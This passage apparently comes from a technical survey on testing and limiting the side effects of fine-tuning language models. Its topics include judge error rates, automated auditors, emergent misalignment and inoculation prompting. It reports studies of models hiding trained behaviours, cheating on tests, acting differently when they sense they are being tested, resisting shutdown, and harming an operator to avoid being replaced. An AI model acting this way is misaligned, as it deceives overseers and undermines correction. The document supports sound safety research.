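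Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts that encouraged unfair lending, however, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as justification rose from 67% to 96%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The researchers call the drop in refusals a collapse, but the starting model hardly ever refused these prompts either. All the published percentages for these prompts are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that there were only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance. The increase in discriminatory reasons is better evidence of harm.

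### Checking an LLM judge

Most of these tests rely on an LLM judge, and judges make errors that more prompts won't remove. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) cites research finding that judges comparing two answers may favour the longer or more authoritative one. The paper's own judges tended to give slightly inflated scores. The quality of judging also varied by language. Without further training, the scores from small models had an average correlation with reference scores of 0.60 in English, 0.57 in Basque and 0.47 in Spanish.

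Some judges also give different scores when they grade the same conversation more than once. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had several models each score the same conversations five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, but GPT-5's scores often varied widely. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate, since it can make the same mistake every time.

Judge errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of answers are really harmful, the judge will report:

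0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067, or 6.7%

Most of the flagged answers are harmless. A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true figure:

(0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

Comparing two models may not cancel the judge's errors, because the judge can make more errors on one model than on the other. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the true rate at 2% but gives the model a blunter style, so the judge now wrongly flags 8% of its harmless answers. The reported rate will rise to 9.6%, although the model is no more harmful than before.

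To estimate the judge's error rates, people need to label a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each answer or what the judge decided. The sample should include plenty of answers that the judge passed, since checking only flagged answers wouldn't show the judge's misses. Two people should label some of the same answers, because a judge can't be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. The developer should calculate the error rates separately for each model and group of prompts.

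Gupta and colleagues compared 11 judges with human scores on 40 conversations. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It agreed with people most consistently on very low and very high scores, which helps when counting clear cases. But with only 40 conversations, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions using Claude models' mistakes, which may have favoured Opus.

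The judge used in training should not also be used for the final test. If it tends to accept false claims that contain precise dates, training will encourage such claims, and the judge will score the model as more accurate. Several of the factuality experiments described earlier used the same model or scoring method for both training and testing, so some of their gains may come from the judge's errors. A judge from another company is a better choice for the final test, but it may share some of those errors, so the developer also needs human labels for answers the model writes after training.

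Fine-tuning the judge does not always help either. Zubiaga and colleagues found that it helped when the training data resembled the test, but training on a different kind of evaluation data could make larger judges worse.

### Searching for unexpected changes

Fixed tests can only find changes that someone thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest what else has changed. Two versions of a model answer the same prompts, which are grouped by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between the versions. Another model then tries to use that description to identify which version wrote which answers to new prompts. The method keeps only descriptions that pass a statistical test, corrected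 for the number of descriptions tested.

One experiment edited a Llama model's weights directly to change ten stored facts. A standard yes/no test of personality and values showed almost no change, but a search for behavioral changes found that the edited model often brought up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, even when asked about entertainers. One of the edits had involved Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model also seemed more willing to justify harm.

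The results also depend on the choice of prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the search found no differences on prompts about personality, but it found slightly more incomplete and incorrect answers on prompts about particular people and things. Each description cost about nine cents to generate and test, so a search over a few hundred is cheap. But Pope and colleagues warn that the method looks at typical answers and may miss rare failures.

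Kempf and colleagues ran a similar search using 1,000 real user requests. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the search found the harmful advice, more factual errors and shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. In a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman, it found side effects, namely shorter answers and more factual errors, but missed the assumption itself because the model never stated it on those prompts.

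### Automated auditors

Some problems appear only in longer conversations, or when a model can use software tools. Anthropic's Petri, first released in October 2025, tests for these by having an auditor model play the user and simulate the tools for the tested model. A judge then scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception. Bloom, released two months later, starts from a written description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover problems and Bloom to measure their frequency.

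In a test on ten models that had secret instructions to behave oddly, Bloom distinguished nine from the same models without the instructions. The exception was a model told to promote itself, because the same model promoted itself about as often without the instruction.

For a before-and-after comparison, the developer should keep the auditor, scenarios and judge the same. The conversations will still differ because the auditor reacts to the model's replies. Bloom can also use identical single-turn prompts, which allow the before and after responses to be properly paired but lack the benefits of a long conversation.

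An auditor's scores can depend heavily on what it is given to read. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how often coding models cheated on impossible tasks, scored from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor a real software project as inspiration reduced one model's average score from 4.8 to 1.3. In another pairing, giving it records of the model's behaviour on a related test raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the related test alone produced most of that increase, so the auditor had probably learned how to provoke cheating in general. The three judges agreed only moderately. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also cautions that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios.

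Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Petri 2.0 added a filter for implausible auditor behaviour and rewrote its scenarios, which together roughly halved how often Claude models mentioned being tested. The changes also made some planted temptations so subtle that models overlooked them, which lowered one measure of misbehaviour for the wrong reason. Fine-tuning could also change how readily a model recognises a test, and the developer might mistake this for a change in the model's conduct.

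Anthropic handed Petri to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, incorporates Bloom and has an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the add-on tests a model inside a real coding agent, with the agent's actual system prompt and tools. This should suit developers who plan to use their fine-tuned model in such an agent, since the auditor no longer has to make up a system prompt and tools.

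The best evidence on what auditors miss comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

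| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and Petri's results | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

With Petri's results, the investigator found some behaviours more often and others less often. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The test used the first version of Petri with its standard scenarios, which mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, so scenarios written for the product might work better. Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning may also be easier to find than these behaviours, because nobody has trained the model to conceal them.

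*ANCHOR* (2026) uses an auditor that plays a malicious user to test whether software agents will help with serious crimes. It found that existing auditors either refused that role or failed to obtain harmful results, which made the tested models look safer than they were.

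## Predicting side effects and limiting them in training

The tests in the last section need a finished model, so they reveal problems only after the developer has paid for the training. Predicting a problem beforehand, or training in a way that makes it less likely, would be cheaper. Researchers have made progress on both, though mostly with harmful traits that they trained into models on purpose. Hardly any of this work involved factuality training, so how well the methods would work there is partly guesswork.

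### A line that links two rates

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether how often a model shows a trained trait on the training topic predicts how often it shows that trait on other topics. They used five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (two sizes of Qwen2.5, plus Llama-3, OLMo-3 and Falcon Mamba). They taught unsafe advice with medical or extreme-sports questions, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when the users are wrong, with legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million, and on one model they also varied other settings, such as the amount of data. Some of the resulting models almost never showed the trait, and others almost always did.

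A judge model then measured how often each one showed the trait on the training topic and on others, such as cooking or home repairs. For each pair of topics, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 95% to 99% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 75%. The slope, β, shows how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it. The intercept, α, sets the out-of-domain rate when the in-domain rate is 50%.

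Suppose a developer has trained a model on bad medical advice, and 80% of its medical answers are unsafe. For home repairs, a slope of 0.6 is realistic, since Mukherjee and colleagues found slopes of 0.56 to 0.70 for this pair of topics, depending on the judge. The intercept of −0.6 is an assumption for illustration. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, so the formula gives −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.84 ≈ −0.10, which converts back to a rate of 46%. The same line gives these predictions:

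| Unsafe medical answers | Predicted unsafe home-repair answers |
|---|---|
| 20% | 13% |
| 50% | 27% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 65% |

The line fitted well in all 14 pairs of topics in the main analysis, with an R² (the share of the variation the line explains) of at least 0.9. Predicting a new model's results is harder. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, so if the line predicts 46%, the actual result could easily be 36% or 56%.

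In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line predicted less accurately than the fifth model's own average. OLMo was one of the clearest exceptions, with a slope from extreme sports to medicine of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others.

The measured rate also depends on the judge's criteria. On the same set of about 547,000 answers, the criteria in the main analysis classed 25% as unsafe, while those of Betley and colleagues classed 4% as misaligned. Both sets of criteria produced a line, but a developer can't fit the line with one judge and use rates from another.

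The formula is most useful to a developer who trains many similar models, because its line must first be fitted to out-of-domain rates measured on several of them. The formula also describes how one trait spreads between topics, so it can't predict whether factuality training will weaken refusals.

Many common training settings moved models along the line without changing its slope much. For the larger Qwen model, the slope varied by at most 0.13 across different sizes of LoRA correction and strengths of weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). A developer who uses these settings to stop a behaviour from spreading will mostly teach the behaviour less well.

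### Predicting effects from the training data

The line is no help with a side effect that nobody has thought to measure. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at the research lab Transluce (2026) tested whether people or models can foresee such effects by reading the training data. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets, each of which makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Many look like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Ye and colleagues also cite a commercial example, a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that made the model more dishonest.

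In one study, 21 machine-learning researchers guessed which of eight behaviours a dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because about 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist shutdown. Always giving that answer would have beaten the human experts, and GPT-5.6 often gave it. When only the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause is counted, GPT-5.6 still did clearly better, scoring 57% against the experts' 21% and 12.5% for guessing. Asking a strong model to read the data is an easy first check, but on this evidence it would miss the main effect over 40% of the time.

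The effects seem to come largely from the data, since 72% of the datasets also produced them in all five other models the researchers tried, as did 53% of the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict. Many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training on the same data.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, also try to predict what training on a dataset would do, using the starting model's activations. They run the training examples through the model, average the activations at the end of each example, and add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers test questions. Its answers are the prediction. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on datasets that shift a model's favourite animal, leader or place, even though people and language models had removed every visible reference to that favourite.

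| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but greatly underestimates the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. A keyword search and a reading by GPT-4o found nothing in the four datasets, so the method detects something they miss. The method took 10% to 27% of the computing time of actual training. However, Wang and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't pick the best multiple, so predictions in practice would probably be worse.

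In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value changes its commitment to others, and whether the effect is larger for the values most similar to it. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained four base models on one value at a time, and tested the resulting models on about 11,000 scenarios in which two values conflict.

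How well the similarity between two values predicts side effects depends on the measure of similarity. When the researchers compared the values' written descriptions, the correlation with the actual effects was 0.05, which is almost useless. It rose to 0.45 when they compared the model's activations on answers that supported or opposed each value. Such a measure could reach at most about 0.89, because it gives one score for each pair of values, while training on one can affect the other more than the reverse. A correlation of 0.45 could help a developer decide which side effects to test first, but it is too weak to replace the tests. The result for descriptions gives reason to doubt that training a model to "be accurate" will mainly affect behaviours that sound similar.

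### Training only the later layers

Since ordinary settings hardly changed the slope of their line, Mukherjee and colleagues tried updating only three consecutive layers of the network. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of topics. For the larger Qwen model, it also gave a lower slope than training all layers, by a median of 0.28.

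A flatter line mainly helps when the model has learned the trait well. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.37 for the last three layers. With the same assumed intercept as before, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 95% of the time would give unsafe home-repair answers 50% of the time, down from 65%. For a model that gives unsafe medical answers 20% of the time, the predicted home-repair rate rises from 13% to 18%.

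The measured rates fit this pattern. The researchers paired models trained only on the first layers with models trained only on the last layers that had almost the same in-domain rate. The out-of-domain rate was lower with last-layer training by a median of only 2 points across all pairs, but by 28 points where the in-domain rate was at least 50%. The benefit over ordinary training is probably smaller, because training only the first layers sometimes spreads a trait more than training all layers does.

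The method did not confine sycophancy to the training topic. Whichever layers the researchers trained, the models were about as sycophantic on new topics. Nobody knows why the method affects sycophancy and unsafe advice differently, or why the depth of the trained layers matters for unsafe advice.

For factuality, a flatter slope could be a disadvantage. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen model on reading comprehension, training only later layers also made gains on the original test carry over less to other tests. A developer who hopes that gains in accuracy will carry over from biographies to medical questions may therefore get better results by training all the layers.

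### Adding data to protect other behaviour

The simplest way to protect a behaviour is to include examples of it in the training data. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT when it mixed in pretraining text. A KL penalty uses the extra examples differently. The model doesn't learn to reproduce them, but training penalises it for answering them differently from the starting model:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × KL divergence on the protected examples

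The setting λ controls how much weight the protected examples get. The drift penalty in reinforcement learning normally applies to the training prompts, so it also resists the change the developer wants. Here the penalty applies to other prompts, which leaves the model freer to change on the new task.

In a 2025 project on what they call selective generalisation, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to keep the harm within medicine. Mixing these examples into the training data did not prevent broad misalignment, because the model learned to behave well on the examples but not elsewhere. Giving the examples enough weight did prevent it, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. A KL penalty on the examples gave a better compromise than mixing or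 more complicated methods. It did not remove the trade-off, and it requires the developer to keep the starting model for comparison.

Their other experiment is closer to factuality. They trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the proposed answer was always right. The model got better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly on its own. It did this with other maths problems and, to a lesser extent, with questions about capital cities and medicine. Every training example was correct, but the data never showed the model disagreeing with anyone, which is also true of a set of ordinary biography requests.

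The protective examples had to be close to the behaviour they were meant to protect. Examples of correcting users about common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject, but examples about more distant subjects, such as capital cities, did not. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a biography developer who wants the model to reject false premises should include examples of it doing so with premises about people. General examples of good behaviour may not be enough. The single-fact pairs in *Beyond Under-Alignment* may have helped for a similar reason.

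### Taking smaller steps when the loss is high

Azarbal and colleagues' methods require the developer to know which behaviour to protect. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose a method called FINCH that needs no extra data. It changes only the size of each training step:

learning rate = base rate ÷ √(recent average loss)

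With a base rate of 0.00001, the learning rate is 0.000005 when the loss is 4 and 0.00002 when the loss is 0.25. FINCH also caps the learning rate, so the steps can't become too large as the loss approaches zero.

FINCH is based on a theorem about how much one small training step can increase the loss on old tasks. Under some conditions, the maximum increase is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. With a fixed learning rate, this limit is highest at the start, when the new material is least familiar. FINCH adjusts the learning rate to keep the limit about the same throughout. The experimental results matter more than the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the damage and applies to a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments.

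One task was to learn facts about 200 fictional authors. All of these facts were new to the model, and Gekhman and colleagues had found that training on such facts encourages errors elsewhere. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the new facts, followed by the change in points on other tests. HaluEval tests whether a model can pick out an invented answer. The last column measures how far off the model's stated confidence is, so an increase is bad.

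| Method | New facts | General ability | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Confidence error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| Penalty on changing the weights | 83.5% | −5.4 | −12.0 | −1.2 | +13.6 |
| Ignoring the most surprising tokens | 53.8% | +0.6 | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
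| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

With FINCH, the model learned the new facts as well as it did with ordinary training and lost far less. LoRA did slightly more damage to truthfulness than training all the weights, although many developers assume it does less. Ignoring surprising tokens preserved almost everything, but the model learned almost none of the new facts, presumably because the surprising tokens were the new names and dates.

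FINCH cut the total loss of general ability across two models and three tasks from 61.9 points to 3.9, or by about 93%. In that total, gains on one benchmark offset losses on another. Llama-3-8B, for example, still lost 4.2 points on one test of common sense after training on the task about authors. FINCH also left the Qwen model noticeably worse at estimating how likely its answers are to be right, which matters if the developer wants it to indicate when it can't answer reliably.

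The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other methods, because Prashant and colleagues chose their versions by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi, Srebro and Malach had shown that this makes supervised training appear to cause more forgetting than it has to. But simply lowering the fixed learning rate was not a good substitute for FINCH, since it reduced the loss of general ability to 1.5 points but the model reached only 66% on the new facts. FINCH takes little enough compute to be worth trying, though the researchers tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

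### Removing a trait, or asking for it

If the developer knows which unwanted trait the data might teach, they can remove the matching concept from the model's activations during training, as Casademunt and colleagues (2025) do. A model that can't use a concept such as malice while it learns to write insecure code has to find another way to fit the data. The developer first has to find the concept inside the network, and removing it may also damage something useful. Mahmoud and colleagues' related method for preserving refusals protects features instead of removing them.

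Inoculation prompting needs no access to the model's activations. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, then leave it out when people use the model. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals.

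The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used three datasets that cause it: insecure code, answers that cheat on a grading test, and answers expressing odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the single sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

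Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the prompt already explains why an answer is malicious, the model doesn't have to become more malicious in general to predict it. Their controls support this, since a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in code worked, but a similar one that didn't mention them failed. Their account would also explain why training on insecure code is harmless when the user in the training data asks for the code to teach a class.

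A factuality developer could use the method if, for example, the most accurate training answers are also very short. Adding "Answer as briefly as possible" to the training prompts might teach accuracy while tying the brevity to the instruction. This is only a suggestion, and there are several ways it could fail:

- The instruction may not bring out the trait in the starting model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that this was often the case with prompts asking for harmful behaviour, perhaps because the model refused.
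- The model may tie wanted behaviour to the instruction as well. In GPT-4.1, the prompt about Spanish also weakened the use of capitals. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that varying the wording can sometimes bring back the wanted trait, but it often brings back the unwanted one too.
- Longer training may wear the protection down. Anthropic saw this in some of its own experiments with the method.

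The most serious problem is that the trait can come back. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts that had not appeared in training, including "You write insecure code", made their models misaligned again. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, the best warning sign is that a prompt produces activations similar to those of the original instruction. A prompt's wording alone doesn't reveal whether it is risky. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used a made-up token as the instruction, even negated versions of the prompt often brought out the misaligned behaviour.

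Other versions of inoculation prompting act on the model's activations or weights instead of its prompt. Preventative steering, which Anthropic describes as a variant of inoculation prompting, adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Inoculation adapters similarly strengthen the trait during training, using a temporary LoRA adapter. *Inoculation Adapters* reports that these adapters suppress unwanted traits with less damage to wanted ones than prompts do. They also don't rely on the model following an instruction, which it may refuse to do.

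### When clean data strengthens a bad effect

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a case in which combining two precautions, mixing in clean data and inoculation prompting, made a model worse. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers that cheat on a grading test, with an inoculation prompt in front of each. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own clean answers under an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt did not change, so a standard test would have missed the increase.

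The effect was larger with the archaic bird names. The user in every archaic example was called Michael. After training on 600 of these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael's general questions like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9%. Users with other names rarely got such answers.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example has both the bird question and the name Michael, either could predict the old-fashioned style. The language model mostly connects the style with the bird question, so the style rarely appears in answers about anything else. The clean examples show that bird questions can have modern answers, so only the name still predicts the style. The language model then uses the style whenever the name appears, whatever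 the question is about.

The effect requires a feature, such as a name or a system prompt, that appears in the bad examples but not in the clean ones. It was strongest when the clean data otherwise closely resembled the bad data, and adding unrelated instruction data weakened it. This makes extra data harder to choose, because Azarbal and colleagues found that protective examples work best when they are close to the problem. A reasonable compromise is to use similar examples but give them the same names, formats and system prompts as the rest of the data, so that these features don't distinguish the two groups. After training on the final mixture, a developer should also test the model with prompts that resemble each part of the mixture, because separate tests of each dataset could miss the problem completely.

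These experiments used small models and data with a deliberate marker, but ordinary datasets can contain markers by accident. If every biography request in a training set starts with "Write a biography of" and no other request does, the model could learn to be careful, or vague, only after those words.

### Explaining the wanted behaviour first

Training examples rarely show why an answer is good, so a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, mentioned earlier, Li and colleagues try to prevent this by first training the base model on documents that discuss its intended behaviour and the reasons for it, then fine-tuning it on examples as usual.

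The test of the method used a simulated company email agent that finds out it may be replaced and can do something harmful to prevent it. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations that looked nothing like this scenario. The table shows how often two models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
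| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples came close to this result alone. With the documents, the models also needed far fewer examples, about 40 to 60 times fewer when the examples had no written reasoning. This advantage may shrink as the data grows, since on Qwen3-32B a large enough set of examples with reasoning did as well without the documents.

The documents' content also matters. With a bare list of rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted the rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. For a developer training a model for factuality, this suggests explaining why readers need complete and relevant answers as well as correct ones.

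The method requires a lot of training data for narrow fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents. The training also comes before the model becomes an assistant, and a company that customises someone else's finished chatbot usually can't go back to that stage.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later training can undo the benefit of earlier training. In its fictional setting, a model chooses which ship to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the most profitable option. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about following the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated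 the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

The documents also gave limited help with rules that the fine-tuning examples did not show. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the documents, compared with 19% without them. For a Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without demonstrating them. The documents' effect on charter-following overall also depended on the type of training. In a newer Gemma model, they increased it by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

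These results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose examples always agreed with their documents. Baines and colleagues point out that AI companies may use better versions of the method than the public ones they tested. But 2% is a small margin for error. Many factuality datasets rely on automatic checkers, and answers that accept a false premise or state an unsupported claim could easily make up 2% of such a dataset.

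Asking the model about its rules would not reveal the damage. The model trained on the 2% of conflicting examples could still describe the charter, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit about as often as those of the model that followed the rules.

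## How to specify and test the scope of a fine-tuned behaviour

Before training, a developer can decide where the new behaviour should hold, choose training data to match, and set the standard the model has to meet. A scope statement records these decisions, along with where the developer claims the behaviour holds, where they tested it, and what they expect elsewhere. Writing most of the statement before training makes it harder to adjust the standard to fit the results.

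### What goes into a scope statement

A scope statement starts with the target criterion, worded so that people can test it. "Health answers should be accurate" is too vague. A better criterion is "The reference library supports every checkable claim, and the answer includes every warning on the question's checklist", because two people who applied it to the same answer would usually agree.

The specification next lists the inputs the criterion covers: topics, languages, types of task, length of conversation, and the tools the model can use. Training can help with one type of task or one language and do harm in another, as the biography and Hindi experiments showed.

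The developer also has to choose what should happen outside those inputs. The model can behave as the starting model did, abstain, or hand the user over to a person or another service. For example, the developer of a health model might want it to write poems as the starting model did, abstain on rare diseases that the reference library doesn't cover, and hand over users who report chest pain.

The last part lists the behaviours that must not change and the largest acceptable loss on each. A limit of zero isn't practical, and halving a limit roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed to test it.

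### Ideas from cars and medical devices

Engineers in automated driving already write statements like this. SAE J3016, a standard quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), calls the conditions a driving system is designed for its "operational design domain". Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a set area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. For factuality, the equivalent might be questions from adults about common illnesses, in English or Spanish.

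Richard Hawkins writes in *Defining the operating environment* that a manufacturer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within its stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by returning control to the driver. A manufacturer that can't show the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them.

Most of this also applies to language models, but out-of-scope conditions are harder to detect. A car can measure rain or darkness, whereas a chatbot has only the user's words, which may not mention that the patient is a child.

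Developers can borrow the idea of intended use from medical-device regulation. A manufacturer states what a device is for and which patients it suits, and regulators judge its safety and performance for that use. Advertising also counts as evidence of intended use, so a company can't label a product "general information" and sell it as a way to diagnose cancer. A developer who fine-tunes a model for factuality could similarly state that the model explains common conditions to adults and is not for diagnosis.

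*What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from outside medicine, an application that turns football statistics into text about a player. Its intended-use statement allows education but rules out professional scouting because the data is old and the functions are limited. Giving the reason helps readers judge similar uses that the statement doesn't mention.

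### Three types of test

A scope statement needs tests, and software engineering methods can help in devising them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted these methods to language systems in a tool called CheckList. They tried it on sentiment analysis systems, which decide whether a text is positive or negative. CheckList has three types of test, and the last column of the table applies each to factuality.

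| Type | What it checks | Sentiment example | Factuality example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | The system handles a simple case | "I didn't love the food" is negative | "Do antibiotics cure a cold?" gets a clear no |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change makes no difference | A different city leaves the sentiment the same | Adding "I've been feeling low" leaves the medical facts the same |
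| Directional expectation | A relevant change moves the answer the right way | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make the sentiment more positive | Adding "I take warfarin", a blood thinner, to a question about ibuprofen brings a warning about bleeding |

CheckList's simple test cases exposed serious faults in commercial sentiment analysis systems. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems failed every time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and Google's failed 90% of the time. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

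*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's input changes, such as typos and synonyms, for large language models. Invariance and directional tests are convenient for testing factuality because they compare two answers from the same model and need no reference answer. The example about feeling low is worth including because the warm models made more mistakes when users mentioned sadness.

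A model passes an invariance test even if it gives the same wrong answer twice, so the developer also needs tests with known answers. Long answers are worded differently each time, so the developer has to compare their claims instead, usually with an LLM judge. Asking the original question twice shows how often the model contradicts itself even when the question hasn't changed.

### Specifications from AI companies

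Some AI companies publish much broader documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its rules in five levels of authority. Users and developers can't override the top level, but context can override the lowest. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explaining the company's reasons, though Anthropic can add specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice.

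These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave in any conversation. A scope statement covers one trained change and ties each claim to a test and a comparison with the starting model. This testing matters because the companies' models don't always behave as described. OpenAI wrote that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) gives a similar warning.

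Anthropic reports some of the gaps in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported better adherence to the constitution than for Sonnet 4.6, but minor losses elsewhere, including weaker resistance to harmful system prompts. The comparison is with an earlier product, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one round of training.

In October 2026, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). It also dropped most of its style rules. Values may guide a model better in situations that no rule covers, but they are probably harder to test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised an earlier version of Anthropic's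 constitution for not specifying what Claude should do when values conflict. In those cases, a tester has no written answer to compare with the model's.

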